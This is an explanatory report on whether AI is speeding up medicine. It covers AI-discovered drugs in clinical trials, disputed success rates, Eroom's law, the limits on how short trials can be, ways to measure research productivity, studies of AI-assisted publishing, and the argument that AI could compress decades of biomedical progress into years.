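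### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

The most careful recent count is *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, which Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports the count's figures in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). By December 2025, 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I, and eight of those had also completed Phase II. Completing a phase means only that the trial ended, whether or not the drug succeeded.

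By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that the trackers classify as AI-discovered. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates.

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess candidate molecules for a known target | Phase III complete, under FDA review |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody against a known target | Phase III, results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |
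| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Proposed the target and designed the molecule | Phase III, results expected in October 2029 |

Zasocitinib will probably be the first to get an FDA decision, which pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects in mid-March 2027. In two Phase III trials, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a trial of about 600 people that compared zasocitinib with an older approved drug that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent on the older drug.

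This is strong evidence for the drug but much weaker evidence for AI. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

Under a broader definition, an AI discovery already has FDA approval. In February 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The FDA approved that use in May 2022. It took just over two years because doctors already knew the drug's main risks and COVID-19 patients got better or worse within weeks.

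How much money a company raises is a poor guide to its progress in clinical trials. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not tested a drug in people or announced which drugs it is working on, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Demis Hassabis, who heads both companies, first expected trials by the end of 2025 and later by the end of 2026.

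### Do AI-discovered drugs fail less often?

Most claims about the success rates of AI-discovered drugs are based on one study, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024). It examined drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 that had entered trials since 2015, most of which were still in trials in 2023. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the study's counts as 21 successes among 24 drugs in Phase I (87.5 per cent) and 4 among 10 in Phase II (40 per cent).

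Both samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Phase I rate runs from about 68 to 97 per cent, so the true rate is probably above BIO's average of 52 per cent but might be no higher than the FDA's figure of 70 per cent. For Phase II, the interval runs from 12 to 74 per cent, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than half to more than double the industry's.

Sources also disagree about the industry's Phase II success rate. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared the 40 per cent with an industry average of 29 per cent and saw an improvement. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical average at about 40 per cent, which would mean there was no improvement. Even if 29 per cent is the right baseline, about 140 AI-discovered drugs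 would have to finish Phase II before researchers had a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40 per cent from that baseline.

The gap between the phases would make sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at finding the causes of disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it and how toxic it is. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients.

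Several failures fit this explanation. BenevolentAI's eczema cream BEN-2293 was safe in 91 adults but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, was also safe, but Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports little evidence that it worked. Recursion dropped it in May 2025. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a blood marker of nerve damage rose in patients taking Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, when it was supposed to fall. There are exceptions, such as Schrödinger's cancer drug SGR-2921, which the company abandoned after two patients died from the treatment in Phase I.

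The high success rate in Phase I may also reflect the choice of projects. Andreas Bender and colleagues argue that most AI programmes work on well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with conventional drugs for similar targets and diseases.

The success rates also depend on what companies report. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the outcomes in the 2024 study came from the companies. A company is quick to announce a success but may drop a disappointing programme without announcing it, and that programme is then counted as unfinished instead of failed. If five such programmes had stalled in Phase I, counting them as failures would make the success rate 21 of 29, or 72 per cent.

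Finally, companies can decide whether to call a drug AI-discovered. Haque and colleagues found eight drugs that had completed Phase II, fewer than the ten in the older study, so the two teams must have used different criteria. The tracker Medspark counted more than 173 AI-designed programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. That sevenfold growth is doubtful, because the 2024 study found 67 drugs already in trials in 2023.

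The label can also change after a result is known. DSP-1181, usually described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than a year of exploratory research instead of the usual 4.5 years. The Japanese company Sumitomo dropped it after Phase I. The head of Exscientia, the AI company involved, then pointed out that his firm had only designed the molecule and that Sumitomo had made the clinical decisions.

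### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of what AI can do, because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's trial.

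Software from Insilico Medicine ranked possible targets and put forward TNIK, an enzyme that, according to the trial's lead investigator, nobody had linked to fibrosis before. A second program generated molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that this program looked for molecules that would form hydrogen bonds with a specific spot on the enzyme, and added a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby.

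Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that getting from the target to a candidate ready for the final animal safety studies took about 18 months. The drug reached Phase I within 30 months, which usually takes three to six years according to the critical review *AI in Drug Discovery*. In Phase I, 78 healthy volunteers tolerated it well.

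Insilico's estimates of the speed-up vary with the baseline. The company says it now takes an average of 13 months to find a candidate. *AI Meets IPF*, a post by rentosertib's developers, compares this with 2.5 to 4 years without AI, while the company's chief executive has used 4.5 years. The speed-up for this step therefore ranges from 2.3-fold to 4.2-fold.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase IIa trial, in which 71 patients in China were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. There were 17 patients on placebo and 54 on the drug, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The primary endpoint was safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups.

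The team also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the group taking the highest daily dose, 60 milligrams, in one go, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo. If the placebo figure is about equally uncertain, as the similar group sizes suggest, the interval for the 119-millilitre difference runs from about −5 to 242. That range barely includes zero, so chance could explain the difference, though only just.

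The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the drug works, partly because of the patients who left. Only 67 per cent of the high-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88 per cent on placebo. If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average for the high dose is too favourable. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease.

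Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped Phase IIb, which would normally test the dose in more patients, and went straight to Phase III in China. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, it will run in 47 centres and measure the yearly decline in lung capacity.

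The trial's registry entry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Since the last patient needs a year of treatment, recruitment can continue until about October 2028, roughly 25 months after the first patient. Each centre would then enrol one patient every three to four months. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III, if all goes well. Three years would end before the results are due, so approval in 2030 is more likely.

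Human tests began around the start of 2022, so approval in 2030 would come about 10.5 years after Insilico found the target. Without AI, the work before Phase I would have taken three to six years instead of 2.5, for a total of 11 to 14 years. Even on the longer estimate, the whole path would be only 1.3 times as fast with AI.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall by 2010. They called the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

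Research tools improved greatly over the same period. Scannell and colleagues estimate that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many molecules a year, and that reading DNA had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. These faster tools were not enough to make drugs cheaper to develop, which is the strongest historical reason to doubt that AI's speed at early research will produce many more treatments.

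Scannell and colleagues offer four explanations for the decline:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. They compare this to a music industry in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles.
- Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal, and rarely relax the rules again.
- Companies tended to respond to competition by hiring more people and spending more.
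- Companies came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, and overestimated how well this would predict effects in patients.

Rentosertib may face the first of these problems. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* quotes a comment that the two existing drugs are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper, which would make them hard to displace despite their side effects and limited benefits.

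The explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If strict regulation is the main cause, AI will make little difference until the rules change. If screening is the main cause, AI could make things worse by producing more candidates of the same kind, or better by predicting more accurately what will work in people.

Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in 2016 that accurate prediction matters much more than the number of candidates. A simple model shows why. Suppose a laboratory test's scores have a correlation ρ with the drugs' true effects in people, and a company picks the highest-scoring of n candidates. If both follow a bell curve, the expected true effect of its choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

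expected effect = ρ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws. This is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected effect from 1.25 to 1.6. Raising the correlation to 0.65 does the same with the original 100.

The decline may have stopped. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that productivity had recovered somewhat since 2010, partly because of better genetic evidence about drug targets. More drugs for rare diseases and cancers, which can often win approval after smaller trials, may also have helped. ITIF is less optimistic and says approvals have held roughly steady over the past decade while spending has grown. Both could be right if the recovery was mostly over by the late 2010s.

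### How much faster could trials be?

One way to shorten a trial is to measure a biomarker, an early sign such as the size of a tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The FDA can grant accelerated approval on this basis. RTTNews' *FDA Approves New Treatment Option For Adults With Rare Brain Cancer* (2026) describes a December 2026 approval that relied on how many patients' tumours responded and for how long. About 1,500 Americans a year develop this cancer, so a trial of 300 people would need a fifth of a year's new patients. Researchers are still testing in another trial whether the drug really benefits patients.

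But a treatment can improve a biomarker without improving survival. In November 2026, BioSpace reported that the FDA had rejected the lung cancer drug ivonescimab because its Phase III trial did not show that patients lived longer, although the drug had delayed tumour growth. In a trial in the late 1980s, heart-attack survivors given either of two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats died more than twice as often as those on placebo. Doctors had expected the drugs to save lives. AI may find better biomarkers, but researchers can only confirm that one predicts survival by following patients until enough of them have died.

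Without a good biomarker, shortening a trial can make it take longer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference Δ between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 · (σ/Δ)²

patients, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. Suppose a drug for lung scarring preserves 100 millilitres of lung capacity a year and σ is 250. A one-year trial needs 100 patients per group. After 12 weeks the difference is only 23 millilitres, so a trial that stopped then would need about 1,900 per group. At the recruitment rate planned for rentosertib's trial, finding them would take more than 24 years.

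Faster recruitment would therefore help a great deal. Rentosertib's trial would finish about a year sooner if it enrolled patients twice as fast. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI for early-phase clinical trials* calls finding the right patients the biggest challenge for early trials, and describes a language model that matches patients to trials almost as well as experts. Such a program can find eligible patients, but they still have to agree to take part and travel to a hospital.

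Better trial design can also save time. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, tested several COVID-19 treatments at once against a shared control group in ordinary hospitals. It took about 100 days to show that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. Regulators can speed up their reviews too. Zasocitinib has priority review, which takes about six months instead of the usual ten to twelve.

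None of this changes how quickly a disease responds to treatment. RECOVERY was so fast partly because it could measure deaths after 28 days. The need to detect rare side effects also limits how fast a trial can be. If none of n patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a trial needs about 3,000 people to rule out a harm that affects more than one in 1,000. Detecting a harm that takes five years to appear requires following patients for that long, however many the trial recruits.

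For many diseases, though, this limit is well below the time drugs take today. Suppose the developer of a drug like rentosertib could recruit every patient on the first day and start each phase as soon as the last one ended. Three months of Phase I, 12 weeks of Phase II, a year of Phase III and a six-month review would take about two years, compared with the eight that rentosertib will probably need. The other six years go on recruitment, planning and waiting, which people could shorten with or without AI. But for a drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds, the body's response could take decades to measure, unless regulators came to trust an earlier sign that the drug works.

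## Measuring the rate of progress of a whole field

To show that AI is speeding up medicine as a whole, researchers would need a measure of the field's progress, records from before and after scientists started using AI, and a good estimate of what would have happened without it. Getting one drug to patients sooner is not enough to show this.

### What to count

Papers are the easiest output to count, and they appear within months or a few years of the work. ITIF's *1 percent increase in local biomedical research publications reduces community's related mortality* (2022) summarises a working paper by Rebecca McKibbin and Bruce Weinberg, who linked growth in a community's medical publications on a disease to fewer local deaths from it. But that link dates from before ChatGPT, when drafting a paper took much longer. If a language model saves scientists writing time, they can publish more papers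 without running more experiments. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from shifts in word use across 1.1 million preprints and papers that, by September 2024, language models had modified up to 22 per cent of the content in computer science and up to 9 per cent in the *Nature* group of journals.

Citations show that other scientists found a paper worth mentioning, and they take several more years to accumulate. Total citations also grow with the number of papers, whatever the papers contain. If a field publishes twice as many papers and each still cites 40 others, the total doubles.

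Patents cover inventions that somebody expects to make money from. They leave out knowledge that nobody can own, such as the finding that a common treatment doesn't work. Most applications become public 18 months after filing, and a decision often takes a year or more after that. A company could also use AI to draft applications for thousands of variants of one molecule, just to keep competitors away from it.

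New drugs are much harder to produce in bulk, because a regulator has to approve each one. But drugs take 10.5 years to get from Phase I to approval, so today's approvals mostly reflect research from before 2016. A simple count of approvals also gives a slightly better psoriasis pill the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease, so AI could raise the count by helping companies make more drugs against familiar targets.

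Years of life gained are the closest measure of what patients want, but they take the longest to appear. VoxEU's *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality* describes an analysis that allows for long lags, because research findings reach medical practice slowly. Smoking, diet and access to doctors also affect how long people live. The measure can also rise without any benefit to patients if it relies on survival after diagnosis. For example, if AI detects a cancer two years earlier but the patient dies on the same day they would have otherwise, survival after diagnosis increases by two years even though the patient lives no longer.

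### Progress per unit of effort

A field can also produce more simply because it employs more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, therefore divide progress by the effort behind it:

research productivity = growth of the outcome / effective research effort

One way to calculate a field's research effort is to divide its research spending by the average pay of a highly educated worker. A field that spends $1 billion when such a worker earns $100,000 has 10,000 effective researchers. Adjusting spending only for inflation, as in Eroom's law, would make effort appear to grow whenever scientists' real pay rises, even if the number of scientists stays the same.

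Bloom and colleagues measure the output of drug research by the number of new drugs approved each year. Between 1970 and 2015, research effort grew by 6.0 per cent a year and research productivity fell by 3.5 per cent a year. Productivity was 11 times lower in 2007 than in 1970, but it then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was five times lower than in 1970.

Their measure for individual diseases is more ambitious. The years of life that progress against a disease saves, per person, are

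share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

If cancer causes 20 per cent of deaths, each cancer death shortens life by 15 years, and the cancer death rate falls by 2 per cent, the gain is 0.2 × 15 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. Spending on each disease is difficult to find, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by counting all publications about the disease, or only those that report clinical trials.

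| Disease | Period | Rise in publications | Fall in productivity per publication | Rise in trial publications | Fall in productivity per trial publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

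A field can progress faster even as its research productivity falls. For all cancers together, publications rose 3.5-fold while productivity fell 1.2-fold, so the yearly gain in years of life was about three times as large in 2006 as in 1975. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006. These figures rely on survival five years after diagnosis, so earlier detection may account for part of the gains.

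Publications become a less reliable measure of effort once AI helps to write them. If language models let cancer researchers write 50 per cent more papers about the same experiments, measured effort would rise by half, and research productivity would appear to fall by a third. Counting only clinical trials is safer, because every trial needs patients.

### Should computers count as researchers?

Spending is harder to use as a measure when machines do some of the work. Suppose a field employs 10,000 researchers at $100,000 each. It then spends another $200 million a year on AI agents that do the work of 20,000 people, and its yearly progress rises by 50 per cent.

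| What counts as effort | Effort before | Effort after | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10,000 | 10,000 | +50% |
| All spending, divided by pay | 10,000 | 12,000 | +25% |
| People, plus AI at its human equivalent | 10,000 | 30,000 | −50% |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures output per scientist, and the second measures the field's output relative to its spending. The third shows that output per hour of research, whether by a person or a machine, has halved, perhaps because the agents' ideas are worse or because the agents are waiting for laboratory space.

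Bloom and colleagues' method gives the second answer, since research spending includes equipment and materials as well as salaries. The method counts only what the field itself pays. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, cost biologists nothing to use, so its benefits would appear as higher research productivity. Bloom and colleagues treat all help from other industries this way, so research productivity in medicine fell despite decades of free or cheap help from better computers.

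The third method depends on knowing how many hours people would have needed, and those estimates are poor. If Robin's two hours of work were counted as 872 human hours, a field that ran it every day would show a huge increase in measured effort, and probably a collapse in measured research productivity. Publishing progress, staff numbers and AI spending separately would be more informative, and would let readers choose the ratio that suits their question.

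### AI users and the range of topics they study

Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine and four other natural sciences in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI, and it identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 per cent. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" here largely means older techniques, such as programs that classify images.

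Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for the others.

Part of this gap could arise even if AI had no effect, because Hao and colleagues classified scientists by whether they had published papers that used AI, and someone who writes more papers has more chances to publish one that did. Suppose 1 per cent of all papers use AI, at random, and that half of scientists write 10 papers each while the other half write 100. The chance of having at least one AI paper is then about 10 per cent for the first group (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63 per cent for the second (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). AI users would average 88 papers and the rest 36, a ratio of almost 2.5.

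Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from those who don't in ambition, funding or access to data. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for adopters when they compared scientists with similar early careers. This comparison removes some of these differences but not those that emerge later, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The team measured the range of topics by converting each paper into 768 numbers that represent its content and calculating how widely a batch of papers spread out. AI papers covered a range 4.63 per cent narrower than other papers did, and the same pattern appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study, so scientists who built on the same AI work took less notice of each other. The availability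 of data, rather than popularity or funding, explained which topics attracted AI.

The 4.63 per cent is a difference in range between AI papers and other papers, not a decline in the range of science over time. If scientists did their AI studies on top of their other work, the total range would not shrink. Papers that use the same technique also share vocabulary, which could make their subjects look more alike than they are. The finding would be more worrying if AI studies grew from under 1 per cent of research to half of it and replaced work on questions with little data.

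A later study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), reports that research using AI scores higher on novelty as well as on citations, especially when scientists adapt AI to the needs of their field. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still be one of hundreds about the same well-studied proteins. Neither study measured whether the findings were true or useful.

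### More preprints after adoption

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots more directly and followed the same authors over time. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what AI-written text looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the wording of the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first preprint whose abstract showed signs of AI writing. They then compared the change in each adopter's output with the change for similar authors who had not adopted.

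| Archive | Main subjects | Preprints | Rise in output after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 1.2 million | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 221,000 | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 676,000 | 59.8% |

Comparing authors with their own past controls for lasting differences between them, such as talent, but not for temporary ones. An author can be recorded as an adopter only in a month with a new preprint, so the recorded date will often fall at the start of a productive period. A scientist who has just finished three experiments has more to write up and more reason to try a writing tool. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown causation.

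The differences between groups suggest that much of the gain came from easier writing. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3 per cent among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by 23.7 to 46.2 per cent, depending on the archive. Scientists who write in a second language can save more time on writing, but there is no obvious reason why their experiments would speed up more.

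Quality was harder to measure. The team checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers written without AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have been published this way. Among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Polished, complex prose therefore no longer helps an editor guess which papers are good, just as more papers are arriving, but this does not mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. The 18-month window is also short for biology, where revisions alone can take longer.

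The same study contains some evidence against the fear that AI narrows what scientists read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Compared with visitors from Google, people who reached arXiv through Bing after the change opened 26.3 per cent more books, and their reading shifted towards newer and less-cited papers.

### Could AI slow science down?

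In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that more output may itself slow progress. The number of papers published per year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the available measures, stayed level or slowed. One measure is the age of Nobel-winning research, counted from publication. In 1970, 90 per cent of it was no more than 20 years old, but by 2015 the share was 50 per cent.

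Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science is simply running out of easy discoveries, since new tools keep opening up new fields. They suspect the problem is that scientists publish too many papers. Scientists can read only so many, so when too many appear, they stick to famous ones and unusual ideas go unnoticed. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which favours safe projects. If they are right, an AI that makes papers easier to produce would make the problem worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

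They expect AI to do harm even if overproduction is not the cause. Scientists can use AI tools without understanding them well enough to notice mistakes, and errors in machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots arrived. Of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none produced a clinically useful tool. AI could also keep wrong theories in use for longer by making them predict well. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding extra circles to the orbits, and better predictions alone would never have led them to the right theory.

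A commenter on the essay objected that it concerns the AI of July 2025, while company leaders who promise a century of progress in a decade mean future systems that may be very different. The objection is a fair reply to a forecast, but it doesn't address the claim that AI had harmed science up to then.

The evidence for a slowdown is also disputable, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede. They think science clearly produces less per unit of effort, but they are less sure that total progress has slowed. AlphaFold is not disruptive according to one popular measure of how much a paper disrupts its field. The delay between discoveries and their Nobel prizes could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or just that the committees have a longer queue of them to reward.

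Evidence on overproduction is mixed. The Bing result suggests that AI search leads people away from famous papers. But Hao and colleagues found that citations are spread less evenly among AI papers than among other papers, with 22.2 per cent of AI papers receiving 80 per cent of the citations. Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* describes a study of over 2,000 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional AI essay. If the same is true of scientific papers, individual scientists could gain from AI while the field's stock of ideas grows more slowly.

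The argument applies best to tools for writing and reviewing literature. An AI that picks better experiments would ease the bottleneck itself by reducing the months wasted in the laboratory. Theory also matters less when the goal is a treatment. Doctors used aspirin for over 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some research aims at practical results instead of understanding, and that AI could speed up science if journals and funders used it to find errors.

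### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper that seemed to provide the missing evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had given its 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, introducing it to teams in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and new products rose by 17 per cent. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

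This was the kind of study the field needed, with random assignment, real laboratories and outcomes other than published papers. Newspapers reported it widely. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, and Acemoglu had won the Nobel prize a few weeks earlier.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the two economists how the tool worked and how the company could have got such results. They could not resolve the questions and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal considering it. The student had by then left MIT. The university cited privacy rules and did not publish its findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what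 was wrong.

Now that the paper has been withdrawn, it is not evidence for or against the claim that AI helps materials scientists. Many readers had believed it for months because its design was right and its numbers were plausible. But the company was anonymous, and outsiders could not inspect its data. The same problem affects several of the speed-ups reported earlier, which come from companies that measured their own systems. A trustworthy study would name the laboratories, register its plan beforehand and let independent researchers see the records.

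### Designs that could show an effect

The design described in the disowned paper is still a good one. Suppose a funder gives 300 laboratories access to an AI system over three years, 100 each year, in an order decided by lottery. In the first year, 100 laboratories with the system can be compared with 200 without it, and in the second year, 200 with it can be compared with 100 without it. Because the order is random, the two groups should have similar ambition and funding. Laboratories are also more likely to agree to wait for the system than to go without it.

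From the third year on, all 300 laboratories have the system, so no comparison group remains. The liver project took almost four years, so staggered access can measure only early results, such as the number of experiments per confirmed finding. Permanently limiting access to a randomly chosen group would allow longer comparisons, but the funder could hardly stop the other laboratories from buying AI themselves. The funder could instead randomise something scarcer, such as free computing and an engineer to help use it.

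A more basic weakness of comparing laboratories is that they compete with each other. Suppose two groups of laboratories each publish 10 papers a year in a leading journal that has room for 20. After one group receives AI, it publishes 12 and the other publishes 8. Comparing the groups would suggest that AI raises output by 50 per cent, although the journal still publishes 20 papers. Shared knowledge causes the opposite error. If the laboratories without AI build on discoveries made by those with it, both groups improve and the difference between them understates the benefit.

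Randomising whole areas of research would avoid most of this. A funder could choose rare diseases at random, give AI support to everyone who studies them, and count confirmed drug targets after ten years. The formula for the size of a clinical trial, n = 16 · (σ/Δ)², roughly estimates how many diseases this would take. If progress varies between diseases with a standard deviation of half the average, detecting a 20 per cent improvement takes 16 × (0.5/0.2)² = 100 diseases in each group. Detecting a doubling takes only about four, though the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. A small experiment could therefore test the boldest claims about AI, but a moderate effect might go unnoticed for a long time.

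Without an experiment, researchers can compare subfields that AI suits well with those it suits less:

effect = (change in suited subfields) − (change in other subfields)

If confirmed findings rise from 20 to 32 a year in the first group and from 20 to 25 in the second, the estimated effect is 12 − 5 = 7 a year. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same method to compare visitors from Bing and Google. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI. That may not hold for the search engines, because people curious about AI may have switched to Bing when the chatbot appeared. It is also doubtful for subfields, because AI suits those with plenty of data, which may already have been growing faster. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed at the same rate before AI arrived.

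AlphaFold allows a closer comparison. In 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for almost all human proteins at once. The predictions added little for proteins whose shapes laboratories had already worked out by experiment, but for many others they gave the first detailed picture. If AlphaFold sped up medicine, the number of drugs entering trials should rise more for proteins that had no detailed picture before the release than for those already worked out by experiment. In *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the blogger seongokryu reports that a study of AlphaFold's use found strong effects on research productivity, though slow experiments and clinical trials can still limit the overall gain.

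## The argument that AI could compress decades of progress into years

No measurement yet shows AI speeding up medicine as a whole, so predictions of a large speed-up rest on argument. In the best-known prediction, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would otherwise make in the next 50 to 100. Fifty years of progress in 5, or 100 in 10, is ten times the normal rate.

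Amodei counts the years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and works on its own for days or weeks at a time. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In 2024, he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

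Amodei's list of likely results includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years, and cutting cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. The cancer forecast goes further than a tenfold rate implies. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent fall would take 148 years. At ten times that pace, they would fall by about 18 per cent a year, which would soon show in national statistics.

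### Why tenfold and not more

Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would solve everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. He compares research to an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots if it has run out of planes. More intelligence likewise helps only until something else runs short, and he names five things that might:

- **Speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
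- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very capable AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** Trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can get around these.

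He thinks the main limits in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that human rules matter later, in clinical trials. He expects AI to get around many of these limits eventually, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals.

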